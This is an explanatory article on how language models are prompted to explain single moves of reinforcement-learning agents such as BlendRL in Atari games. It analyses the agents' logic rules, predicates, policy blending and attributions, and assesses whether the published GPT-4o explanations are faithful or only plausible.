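# Language-model explanations of single actions by game-playing reinforcement-learning agents

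## Game-playing agents and what it means to explain one action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over millions of attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers often train agents on video games, where the score serves as the reward. A well-trained agent can outscore a person, but its developers may not know why it turned left at a given moment. One way to get an explanation is to give a large language model a written description of the game, some facts about the situation and the action the agent took, and ask it to give a reason in a few sentences. This language model, called the explainer, did not choose the action and takes no part in the game.

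### State, action, reward and policy

In Kangaroo, an Atari 2600 game, the player steers a mother kangaroo up a series of platforms to rescue her joey. The player has three lives and can climb ladders, pick up fruit and punch monkeys, according to the *Kangaroo* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment. Agents that play such games usually train in this software, which runs the original games in an emulator. It now supports over a hundred of them, according to *STORI* (2025), a benchmark built on it.

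The *state* is the situation at one moment. For most Atari agents it is the screen, which has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. A single frame does not show which way a coconut is flying, so developers usually feed the agent the last few frames. The *action* is one of 18 joystick inputs: eight directions with or without the fire button, the fire button alone, and doing nothing. The *reward* is typically the change in the score from one frame to the next, as *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes.

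Training pushes an agent towards a high *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) sets γ to 0.99 for its Kangaroo agents, so a point a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Rescuing the joey affects the return only through the points it brings, so training favours punching monkeys on the ground floor if that brings more.

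The agent learns a *policy*, a function π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in state s. In some state of Kangaroo, a policy might give "right" a probability of 0.8 and "up" 0.1, and spread the remainder over the other sixteen moves. The agent then draws its action from these probabilities. Explaining why it went right therefore means explaining what made the probability of "right" so high. If the agent draws a move with a probability of 0.01, much of the explanation is chance.

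Most Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions" to add randomness. At each step, the emulator has a fixed probability of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one, set to 0.25 in the current version of Kangaroo. The kangaroo therefore does not always do what the agent chose, so anyone explaining a choice has to take it from the agent's output rather than infer it from the screen.

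Three other Atari games come up often in this work. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, picks up divers, shoots or dodges enemies, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. Donkey Kong has ladders, as Kangaroo does, and the player must also jump over rolling barrels. Pong is table tennis with two paddles and a ball.

In most agents the policy is a neural network, so the reason for a move can't simply be looked up in it. The purely neural agent that Shindo and colleagues trained for comparison has three layers that scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 512 units, for a total of roughly 1.7 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Anyone with the file can print all the weights and compute the 18 probabilities for any screen. But no weight is labelled "ladder" or anything similar, and most of them contribute to the response to many different screens. The reason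 for a move is spread over a chain of multiplications and sums too long to follow by eye.

Good play does not show what an agent bases its actions on either. Shindo and colleagues cite earlier work finding that neural agents playing Pong tend to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle rather than the ball's. A spectator would not guess this from ordinary matches, but it becomes apparent when someone changes the game slightly and the agent fails.

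### One action or the whole policy

An explanation of an agent can cover its whole policy, its choice of a single action, or a sequence of moves. The first is usually called *global* and the second *local*. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) sorted more than 250 papers by what they try to explain and counted 176 on the whole policy, 90 on single actions, and 13 on sequences.

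A global explanation can be a video or a text. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, one of the methods in the survey, shows short video clips around the states where the choice of action matters most, which it finds using the agent's own estimates of future return. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 episodes (complete games) for each of several agents in small grid worlds, converted every observation and action into words with a rule-based program, and had a language model summarise the result. For an agent that had to unlock a door, the language model wrote that the agent tended to turn towards the nearest key or door once it was in view, and that episodes lasted 15 to 25 steps. The measured average was 20.25 steps.

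That summary helps someone who wants to know what kind of player the agent is. It doesn't explain why the agent turned left at the twelfth step of one particular game, where it may have departed from its habit. A single-action explanation addresses that step, but it can't be checked against the agent's average behaviour. It does usually imply something about neighbouring states, which can be checked. For example, "It moved right because the ladder was on the right" implies that the agent would have moved left if the ladder had been on the left.

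### Opaque agents and readable ones

Some researchers take a finished, opaque agent and interpret it with a separate method. Others restrict the agent from the start to a form that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program. *TREX* (2026) gives the standard names for these two approaches, *post-hoc* and *intrinsic*.

Among the works Saulières lists that produce a readable version of a policy, 54 train an agent that is readable by design and 34 train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates an opaque agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate. Its method needs only a record of states and actions. It fits a decision tree to that record, derives a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree, and passes the description to a language model. Agents that are readable by design include BlendRL, which combines a neural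 network with logical rules, and INSIGHT, whose policy is expressed as equations.

A readable form helps, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone still has to verify. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each input word. Many researchers took those weights to be the network's reasons until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. With game-playing agents, there is an additional risk because a language model writes the user's explanation after the fact. Even if the agent's rules are perfectly legible, the model may add to them or leave something out.

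### What the explainer receives

Shindo and colleagues published prompts that illustrate the basic method. For Kangaroo, the *task description* is that the player must climb ladders to reach the joey and deal with monkeys on the way. The *observed facts* are that the player is to the left of ladder1 and on the same floor. The *action taken* is "right". From these, the language model wrote that the agent had moved right towards ladder1 because climbing it is necessary to reach the joey.

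It reads well and may be correct, but the explainer produced it from only the task description, some facts f(s) about the state s, and the action a that the agent drew from its policy π(a|s). The prompt did not include the agent's 1.7 million weights or the probabilities of the other moves. Suppose two agents have learned quite different policies that both yield "right" in this state, one because of the ladder and the other because of a coconut on the left. If the facts come from the screen alone, both agents lead to the same prompt, so the explainer cannot tell them apart, even though an explanation that is true of one is false of the other.

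An explanation can be more informative about the reason for a move if its facts come from the policy itself. In BlendRL, the facts are the conditions used by the logical part of the agent, so their selection already carries some information about that reason. The potential value of a textual explanation depends heavily on this choice of facts, more than on the language model's skill.

### Explaining another system

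Many papers study whether language models explain their decisions truthfully, but nearly all of them concern models that explain *their own* answers. Only part of this work applies to a model that explains a game-playing agent.

Language models' ability to give plausible explanations does carry over to explaining an agent's action, because it doesn't depend on what the model is asked to explain. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) traces this ability to training on vast amounts of human text and further training on human feedback, both of which teach a model what a convincing reason looks like. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can also distort a sound technical explanation when putting it into words, by over-interpreting it, dropping parts of it or inventing causes.

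When a model explains its own answer, the request for an explanation can change the answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. This problem does not arise with the kangaroo's move, because the move is recorded before the explainer starts to write. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this order "predict-then-explain" and distinguishes it from producing the answer and reasons together.

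Any advantage that language models gain from self-knowledge would not carry over, and it is still unsettled whether they have one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking other models to predict how a given model would answer a slightly altered question, first without and then with an explanation of its original answer. The model's own explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model family. Explanations written by an outside model that had given the same answer removed 28 to 33 per cent. The advantage of self-explanation was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but appeared in all five families.

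Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a larger gap on a harder task. They trained several models to describe what internal signals in an 8-billion-parameter model respond to. On a type of signal absent from the training data, a copy of that model scored about 50 out of 100, while a related 70-billion-parameter model scored at most 34. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites contrary evidence from a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than that of other models.

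The dispute hardly matters for the Kangaroo explainer, which shares no weights with the agent and so is always the outsider. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, outsiders did nearly as well as insiders, but they were language models explaining other language models that had learned from similar text, on questions about patients, employees and incomes. A network trained only on Atari screens and points need not share any of their patterns of behavior, so the outsiders' good scores are weak evidence about explanations of game agents.

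### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects how the system reached its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) define both terms almost identically. In games, a faithful explanation names what actually drove the policy's choice.

Either can occur without the other. Two invented cases:

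- An agent in Kangaroo moves right, and the explainer writes that it is heading for the ladder in order to climb towards the joey. Any player would nod. But this agent has learned to move right whenever the kangaroo is in the left half of the screen. Take the ladder away and it moves right all the same. The text is plausible and unfaithful.
- For the same move, another explainer writes: "Right is because player x number small, under 80, ladder nothing to do." This is ugly, and it makes the agent look stupid, so a reader may well dismiss it. It is also true. Put the kangaroo in the right half of the screen and the agent no longer moves right.

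Nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings of an explanation measure plausibility and should play no part in judging faithfulness, because raters who already knew how the system worked would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to tests of whether an explanation helps people do a task. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although none of the highlights would correctly explain its decision.

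They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and will always leave something out, so it should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for the kind of agent and state in question.

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what the user wants it for. A developer looking for faults, or someone deciding when to trust the agent, needs the actual cause of the move, and for them the ladder explanation is worse than none. Someone who only wants to learn Kangaroo can still benefit from it, because ladders do lead up to the joey, regardless of why this agent moved right.

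## How a game state becomes a list of facts

Before a language model can explain a move in Kangaroo, a program has to state the facts of the game in words. BlendRL, an agent that Shindo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is a useful example because its logical part computes with such facts. The agent runs two policies side by side. A neural network takes in the pixels and handles quick reactions, such as punching a monkey. A set of logical rules takes in a list of objects and handles navigation, such as finding the next ladder. A blending module sets how much each policy counts at every step.

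### From the screen to a list of objects

The list of objects, or *object-centric state*, is a table with one row per object. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), a master's thesis that extends BlendRL, uses four entries per row: whether the object is present, its x and y coordinates, and either its orientation or a value such as the oxygen level. The table for Kangaroo has up to 49 rows, so 196 numbers describe one moment of the game. The neural network in the same agent receives 28,224 numbers from four 84-by-84 greyscale frames.

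The objects come from OCAtari, software that can find them in two ways. One method looks for objects in the image. The other reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and converts them into the same kind of object list, as *OCAtari* (2023) explains. Reading the memory avoids having to recognise objects, since the game already stores where the coconut is, but a robot with a camera has no such memory to read.

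The rules receive a ladder as a row in the table, but the network receives only pixels and may not pick out ladders at all. A textual explanation that the agent noticed a ladder to its right is therefore a fair description of the rules, but may not be true of the network.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

A *predicate* is a property or relation with open slots, such as left_of(Player, Ladder). Filling the slots with particular objects produces a fact, such as left_of(player, ladder1). In ordinary logic a fact is either true or false, but BlendRL gives it a truth value between 0 and 1. This is because training makes small adjustments guided by a gradient, and a value that jumps from false to true doesn't provide a usable one.

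Each predicate has a short Python function that computes its truth value from the object table. For the predicate "the oxygen is empty", Shindo and colleagues suggest sigmoid((x − α)/γ), where x is the oxygen level from 0 to 100, α is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the value changes. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−u), maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1. γ must be negative for the truth value to rise as the oxygen falls. With α = 20 and γ = −5 (invented settings), an oxygen level of 10 gives a truth value of 0.88 and a level of 40 gives 0.02.

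These values do not always behave like the probabilities they resemble. In Seaquest, the submarine can hold six divers, and the paper's appendix computes "the divers are full" as sigmoid(1/(6 − n)) for n divers on board. That gives 0.54 for an empty submarine, 0.73 for five divers and 1 for six. "The divers are not full" is one minus this value, so it never exceeds 0.46, even with no divers on board. The values still rise with the number of divers, and training can compensate for the odd scale. But anyone who wrote out every fact with a value above 0.5 would report that an empty submarine is full.

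The printed function for "close by" applies the sigmoid to the distance between two objects, so the truth value goes up as they move apart. It is 0.5 for a monkey on top of the kangaroo and practically 1 for one more than a few pixels away. The listing may be a simplified version of the agents' code. However, *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to BlendRL, mapped the truth values of BlendRL's "close by enemy" predicate in Seaquest and found them nearly uniform across the screen, which is what such a formula would produce. A sentence like "an enemy is close by" would then carry very little information about where the enemy is.

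Even a sound predicate can mean something different from what its English name suggests. In Kangaroo, the function for left_of also checks whether the player and the ladder are on the same level, so a ladder to the right on a higher level does not count. The sentence "player is on left of ladder1" does not mention this condition. In Seaquest, a diver to the right counts at any depth.

### From facts to action probabilities

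An *action rule* has one or more facts as its conditions and an action as its conclusion, along with a weight that training adjusts. Blending rules have the same form, but their conclusion is which of the two policies to use. Shindo and colleagues print these rules from an agent trained on Kangaroo:

| Conclusion | Conditions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Go up | Player is on a ladder, on the same floor as it | 0.73 |
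| Go right | Player is left of a ladder, on the same floor as it | 0.74 |
| Go left | Player is right of a ladder, on the same floor as it | 0.72 |
| Use the neural policy | A monkey is close by | 0.78 |
| Use the neural policy | A coconut is close by | 0.51 |
| Use the logic policy | Nothing is around the player | 0.11 |

Suppose the kangaroo is standing some way to the left of ladder1, and the functions return 0.9 for left_of, 0.95 for same_floor, 0.1 for on_ladder and 0.05 for right_of. (These values are invented.) BlendRL multiplies the truth values of a rule's conditions and then multiplies the result by the rule's weight:

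- right: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 0.63
- up: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.73 ≈ 0.07
- left: 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.72 ≈ 0.03

If there are several ladders, each one gets its own copy of the rules. BlendRL combines the scores x₁, x₂, … for the same action with the formula γ·log(Σ exp(xᵢ/γ)), which for a small γ is close to the largest score. (This γ is a smoothing setting, unrelated to the one in the oxygen function.) Rößler sets it to 0.01, so two ladders that each score 0.63 for "right" have a combined score of about 0.64. Because the combined score depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring ladder, an explanation that names only one ladder can be accurate.

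A *softmax* then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For the three actions here, this gives 47 per cent for "right", 27 per cent for "up" and 26 per cent for "left". The logic policy would go right less than half the time, even though the facts point clearly to the right, because no score can exceed the largest weight, 0.74. Since e^0.74 is only about twice e^0, no state could give "right" a probability above roughly 51 per cent.

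In Seaquest the effect is more extreme. The printed weights of its six action rules lie between 0.21 and 0.24, so a rule whose conditions are completely true, with all the others completely false, would get a probability of 20 per cent, compared with 17 per cent under an even split. Rößler's full softmax formula has no factor that would sharpen the result. Either these logic policies are very noisy, or the program scales the scores in a way the formulas omit. This matters for explaining single actions because a noisy policy will often make one move when its own facts favour a different one.

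### Blending the two policies

The agent draws its action from a weighted average of the two policies:

π = β·π_neural + (1 − β)·π_logic

The blending weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from state to state. BlendRL computes it from the blending rules, multiplying truth values by weights as before, so β rises when a monkey is nearby and falls when nothing is. The paper does not give the formula that turns the competing scores into β.

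Averaging two policies in this way is equivalent to tossing a biased coin to pick one of them and then drawing the action from it. The share of a move that the rules account for is therefore (1 − β)·π_logic(a) divided by the overall probability π(a).

In the earlier example, the kangaroo is to the left of ladder1 and the rules give "right" a probability of 0.47. If nothing is nearby, β might be 0.2, and the network might give "right" 0.1. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ 0.40, and the rules supply 95 per cent of it. If a monkey approaches, β might rise to 0.9, and the network might give "right" 0.6, perhaps to get within punching range. The overall probability is then 0.59, and the rules supply 8 per cent of it. The action and the facts about the ladder are the same in both cases, but "It went right to reach the ladder" is a good explanation only of the first move.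 The published prompts do not include β, so they contain nothing that would distinguish the two cases.

Mixed cases are probably common, because training encourages them. To stop the agent from switching off one of its policies, Shindo and colleagues add a small bonus, −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β), which is largest at β = 0.5. When they replaced the readable blending rules with a neural network, the average return fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 39.9 to 17.8 in Seaquest, so making this component readable did not reduce performance.

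In the blending rules for Seaquest, having six divers on board favours the logic policy with a weight of 1.0, and a nearby enemy favours the network with a weight of 0.98. Low oxygen favours the logic policy with a weight of only 0.02, even though that policy contains the rule that sends the submarine up for air.

The game scores give a rough idea of how much the rules achieve without the network. NUDGE, one of the agents compared, is an earlier logic-based agent that Shindo and colleagues trained with the same rules as BlendRL. PPO and DQN are standard ways of training a purely neural agent.

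| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (PPO) | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| Neural (DQN) | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| Rules only (NUDGE) | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

The Kangaroo result looks better than it is because the developers switched off the falling coconuts and made the first level repeat. In Seaquest, NUDGE earns 64 points using rules alone, while BlendRL earns 4,204. Most of BlendRL's points therefore depend on aiming and shooting. There are no rules for those moves, so a list of facts from the rules can't explain them.

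### Attributions for facts and pixels

Shindo and colleagues also compute attributions for each of the two policies. For the logic policy they use gradients, which measure how fast the probability of the action changes when a fact's truth value changes slightly. In the example with ladder1, the gradient of the probability of "right" is about 0.18 for left_of and 0.15 for same_floor, so raising left_of by 0.01 would raise the probability by about 0.0018. The gradient is negative for the facts that support the rival actions, at about −0.09 for on_ladder and −0.08 for right_of.

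These numbers are exact but easy to misread. If the kangaroo is directly below a ladder that starts on the next floor, on_ladder could be 0.9 while same_floor is 0.1, because the printed on_ladder function compares only horizontal positions. The slope of the score for "up" is then 0.73 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 with respect to same_floor and 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07 with respect to on_ladder. Because the conditions multiply, the one that is least true limits the score most and gets the largest gradient. An explainer that gave the top-ranked fact as the reason for the move would therefore produce a false statement about the game.

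For the neural policy, they use integrated gradients, which assign a number to every pixel. The method starts from a baseline image, such as a black screen, and fades in the real one. It averages the gradient for each pixel along the way and multiplies that by how much the pixel has changed:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the real image, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's probability for the action. The attributions for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). BlendRL combines the resulting heat map with the logic attributions according to β.

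Shindo and colleagues compared heat maps with logic attributions on individual states from Kangaroo and Seaquest. The heat maps were very noisy and did not highlight the important objects when the logic policy was in control. They were still noisy when the network was in control, but did pick out relevant objects. The logic attributions were tidy throughout, even in states where they missed the monkey next to the player, so tidiness is not evidence that an attribution covers what mattered.

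### Where the rules come from

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote BlendRL's rules before training began. It first proposed predicates from a description of the task, then combined them into action rules, and finally wrote the Python functions that compute the predicates' truth values. Within the logic policy, training changed only the rules' weights.

Shindo and colleagues present this as a way to do without an expert who supplies the rules, but their prompts suggest that an expert still supplies them, in English. The prompt for Kangaroo already tells the agent to go right if it is to the left of a ladder on the same level, to go left if it is to the right of the ladder, and to climb once it is on the ladder. GPT-4o's task was to translate these instructions into logical notation.

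An experiment with the example rules in the prompt supports this reading. The standard prompt includes five well-formed rules from GetOut, a different game. Shindo and colleagues replaced them with worse ones, such as going right whenever an enemy gets close, and counted how often GPT-4o still produced the intended rules in ten attempts:

| Examples in the prompt | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
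|---|---|---|---|
| Five good rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three poor rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One poor rule | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Examples that gave bad advice did no harm as long as there were enough of them to show the notation, because the English instructions already contained the strategy. With no examples, GPT-4o failed every time in all three games. The Seaquest failures printed in the paper are errors of form, such as nesting one condition inside another.

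Training makes some facts count more than others. A second set of printed weights appears to belong to the Donkey Kong agent, because its blending rule refers to barrels. In this set, "right" has a weight of 0.47 and "left" only 0.18, so the same evidence for a ladder counts for much less when the ladder is on the left, a difference that a list of facts without weights doesn't show.

So when the explanation for the agent going right is the ladder, a person supplied the idea that ladders matter. The explanation can still be true, because the ladder fact enters the logic policy's calculation, and lowering its truth value lowers the probability of "right". But the explanation is not evidence that the agent learned by playing that ladders matter.

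### Facts that never reach the prompt

The list can only contain relations for which someone has defined a predicate. Shindo and colleagues' prompts for the action rules did not mention that the kangaroo can punch monkeys, that the submarine can shoot or that the player in Donkey Kong can jump over barrels. They left this out to test whether the network would compensate, and the scores indicate that it did. The omission still limits explanations. If the kangaroo throws a punch, the blending rules can supply the fact that a monkey is nearby, but no action rule connects that fact to the punch.

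Objects can also be missing from the table. In another test, Shindo and colleagues hid each detected object with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent, without retraining the agent, and averaged the results over ten episodes at each level. Returns fell considerably, and in Seaquest, which has many enemies, episodes also became much shorter. They think the main cause is that the blending module no longer detects an enemy and so leaves control with the logic policy.

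The fact "Nothing is around the player" is especially prone to error because it depends on objects being absent from the table. If one monkey is nearby and the table omits it in about 30 per cent of steps, the explainer will receive a false fact in those steps. But the agent did act as if it were alone, so correcting the fact from the screen would make the explanation less faithful.

The final step is to choose which facts to include in the prompt. The two facts in the Kangaroo prompt, both about ladder1, are exactly the conditions of the rule for "right", and the two in the Donkey Kong prompt are the conditions for "left". For a Seaquest submarine that moved down, the facts are that the player is above a diver, that the divers are not full and that nothing is around the player. The last of these matches an instruction for the blending rules. Shindo and colleagues call such facts BlendRL's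 logic explanation, but give no cut-off or procedure for selecting them. The README for their released code describes the truth-value functions and the mapping from rules to joystick actions, but not a selection procedure.

The examples suggest that the facts may be the conditions of whichever rule recommends the action taken. If so, they will always support the move. In the earlier example with the approaching monkey, where the rules supplied 8 per cent of the probability, the prompt would list the two ladder facts and omit the monkey. Including β and the strongest facts for rival moves would at least give the explainer a chance to notice that the listed facts may not account for the move.

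### Learning what a predicate means

The predicates have proved hard to define. Rößler gives the example of a missile being "close by" in Seaquest. A good definition would have to account for the missile's path, speed and size, and for what the player can do about it. A coconut in Kangaroo would need a different definition. Even "on the ladder" takes trial and error to define, because only the game's code determines exactly where the kangaroo can start to climb.

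The original BlendRL paper credits GPT-4o with writing the system's functions, but Shindo, Rößler and colleagues describe them as hand-crafted by experts. Rößler remarks that functions from a language model can need manual refinement, so perhaps people corrected GPT-4o's drafts. The hand-crafted functions performed better in a version of Kangaroo without enemies, where only the logic policy was active. The average return was 3,683 with them and 1,112 with unedited functions that GPT-4o wrote for the comparison.

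GRAIL replaces the spatial functions with small neural networks that learn from play. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a truth value. Reward alone is a weak training signal for these networks, because a successful move to the right shows only that the kangaroo was to the left of some ladder, not which one. The agent might also swap the meanings of "left" and "right". The developers therefore have a language model write a rough version of each function, and penalise the network when its output differs from that version's on a 49 by 49 grid of offsets. The penalty can fade out during training. With drafts from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, GRAIL reached a return of 3,625 in the simplified Kangaroo, close to the result with hand-crafted functions, compared with 1,280 when learning from reward alone.

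In the full games, the learned predicates led to different behaviour, but neither method was clearly better. The Claude-based version of GRAIL scored more points than BlendRL in Kangaroo (8,155 against 5,925) but reached the joey far less often (0.79 times per episode against 3.48). In Seaquest, BlendRL scored 4,706 points but never completed a rescue of six divers, while GRAIL completed about one per episode but scored less than a fifth as many points. An explanation that BlendRL's submarine dives "to rescue the divers" would fit its rules, even though the agent never completed a rescue in these runs.

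Learned predicates also create a new problem for explanations, because a predicate may not match its name. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues found some that responded to the wrong objects even though the agent earned reasonable returns. One version of "left of ladder" had high values for a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. This usually happened when the penalty for disagreeing with the language model's draft was too weak. In such a case, the explainer would receive "player is on left of ladder1", which would be false even though the predicate's value did drive the policy.

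GRAIL does not address the other gaps. People still have to supply the list of predicates, the rules come from a language model before training, and the objects come from OCAtari.

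## How a language model turns facts and an action into an explanation

Once the facts are in words, a single request to a language model is enough to produce an explanation. Shindo and colleagues took the idea from INSIGHT, an agent whose policy is a set of equations. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain INSIGHT's policies and individual decisions. Shindo and colleagues did the same for BlendRL and published three prompts with the resulting explanations, one each for Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong. They don't name the language model, but it was probably GPT-4o, which they used in the rest of their experiments.

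### The three prompts

Each prompt starts with an instruction to explain the agent's action from the task description, the observed facts and the action taken, and to show only the explanation. The Kangaroo prompt also includes a request for a concise answer. The three items follow. The prompt ends with the heading "Textual Explanation:", and the language model continues the text from there.

| Game | Task description, shortened | Observed facts | Action |
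|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Reach the joey; dodge or fire at monkeys; climb ladders to the upper floors | Player is left of ladder1; both are on the same floor | right |
| Seaquest | Rescue divers and watch the oxygen; shoot or dodge enemy submarines; surface with six divers | Player is above a diver; nothing is around the player; divers are not fully collected | down |
| Donkey Kong | Reach the top and rescue Princess Peach; jump over or dodge barrels; climb ladders; avoid flames | Player is right of ladder9; both are on the same floor | left |

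The instruction is worded as if the facts contain a reason for the move. It doesn't include the option of answering that the facts are insufficient, and the request to show only the explanation discourages caveats. The prompts also contain nothing about how BlendRL works, so the explainer isn't given the information that the facts are connected with logical rules, that a neural network shares control, or that the agent was trained to collect points.

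The task descriptions for Kangaroo and Seaquest repeat, almost word for word, what GPT-4o received before training, when it proposed the agent's predicates. Shindo and colleagues cut only the sentences about which way to go. The same description therefore influenced both the agent's rules and the later explanation of its moves. An explanation may fit the rules well because of this shared source, so a good fit is weak evidence that the explainer worked out anything about the agent.

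### What the explainer wrote

For Kangaroo, the explainer gave the need to climb ladder1 as the reason. For Seaquest, it wrote that the submarine went down because a diver was below, no threat was nearby, and more divers were needed. For Donkey Kong, it wrote that the player went left to get to ladder9 and climb towards Princess Peach. The Kangaroo explanation is the longest at 75 words, though it was the only one whose prompt asked for concision. The Seaquest explanation has 57 words and the Donkey Kong explanation has 72.

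The table below traces the main claims to their origin. "Explainer" means that neither the facts nor the task description contains the claim.

| Game | Claim in the explanation | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | The player is left of ladder1, on the same floor | Facts |
| Kangaroo | The agent "observed" this | Explainer, perhaps prompted by the label "Observed Facts" |
| Kangaroo | Climbing ladders is necessary to reach the joey | Task description |
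| Kangaroo | The joey "might be located" on the upper floors | Task description, with doubt added by the explainer |
| Kangaroo | The agent moved right because of the ladder | Explainer |
| Seaquest | A diver is below, nothing is nearby, and the divers are not full | Facts |
| Seaquest | The agent moved down because of these things | Explainer |
| Seaquest | The agent "prioritized" going down | Explainer |
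| Seaquest | It was "managing the absence of immediate external threats" | Explainer |
| Donkey Kong | The player is right of ladder9, on the same floor | Facts |
| Donkey Kong | Climbing leads towards Princess Peach | Task description |
| Donkey Kong | The player needed to approach ladder9 | Explainer, combining the facts and the task description |
| Donkey Kong | Moving left put the player "directly over ladder9" | Explainer |
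| Donkey Kong | The player continued upwards "while avoiding obstacles" | Task description, where it is an aim; the explainer turned it into an event |

The explainer receives facts about the screen and a description of the game, but it supplies every "because" itself, and the "because" is what makes the text an explanation of the agent. In Kangaroo, the link between the facts and the move is a good guess, since the two facts are the conditions of BlendRL's rule for "right". But nothing in the explainer's input showed this, and it might have linked randomly chosen facts from the screen to the move just as confidently. A simple check is to give it an action the agent did not take and see whether it justifies that one too.

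Several of the smaller additions are also misleading. "Prioritized" suggests that the agent weighed going down against something else, but the prompt lists no alternatives. The prompt also doesn't give the distance to ladder9, so the explainer had no basis for writing that one move to the left brought the player there. The Donkey Kong prompt contains no facts about barrels or flames.

The phrase about managing the absence of threats seems to be a distorted copy of the task description, in which the player has to rescue divers "while managing oxygen levels". The explainer had no fact about oxygen, and apparently kept the phrase but replaced oxygen with threats. As a result, the explanation does not mention oxygen, although diving takes the submarine away from its air supply. According to the Farama Foundation's page on Seaquest, the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time, so anyone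 judging whether the move was sensible would want to know how much oxygen was left.

The prompt mistakenly names the captive in Donkey Kong as Princess Peach, a character from the later Mario games, instead of Pauline, and the explainer repeated the mistake. The error is harmless here, but it shows how directly the task description passes into the explanation. A wrong statement about the dangers or the scoring could carry over in the same way.

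The only hedge in the three texts is the "might" about the joey's location, even though the joey is clearly at the top. The explainer did not hedge about the agent's reason for moving right, which is much less certain.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), who evaluated language-model explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, want an explanation to reflect the factors in the agent's actual decision and to connect the action clearly to the agent's objectives. The Kangaroo text connects the move to the objective of reaching the joey, but this is the player's objective as a person described it in the prompt. The agent trained on points, so the explainer had no evidence that the agent was heading for the joey.

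### The Seaquest facts and the rule for moving down

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the facts in the prompt match the conditions of the rule for the action taken, but in Seaquest they mostly don't. The printed Seaquest rule for moving down has a weight of 0.22 and two conditions, that the player is higher than a diver and that the diver is visible. Only one of the three facts in the prompt, "player is above diver", matches a condition. The other two are that nothing is around the player and that the divers are not fully collected. The prompt doesn't mention whether the diver is visible.

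Both additions appear in the English instructions from which GPT-4o wrote the rules. The instruction for moving down included the condition that the divers are not full, and an instruction for the blending rules was to use the logic policy if nothing is around the player. Neither condition is in the printed Seaquest rules. The printed list of facts may come from a different version of the agent, or someone may have assembled it by hand with the instructions in mind.

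A figure in the paper shows the scenes the texts belong to, but it doesn't settle the matter because its labels give only one spatial relation per scene, such as the agent being on the left of the next ladder. The Seaquest label doesn't mention enemies or the number of divers, and it appears to place the diver above the submarine, whereas the prompt places the diver below. The mismatch therefore shows only that the explanation's connection to the policy is unclear, not that the explanation is false.

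The extra facts may still be somewhat relevant to the move, because each is roughly the opposite of a condition in the printed rules. A nearby enemy or missile favours the neural network, so "nothing is around" implies that the rules have more influence. Having six divers on board favours surfacing, so "not fully collected" weakens the case for surfacing instead of moving down.

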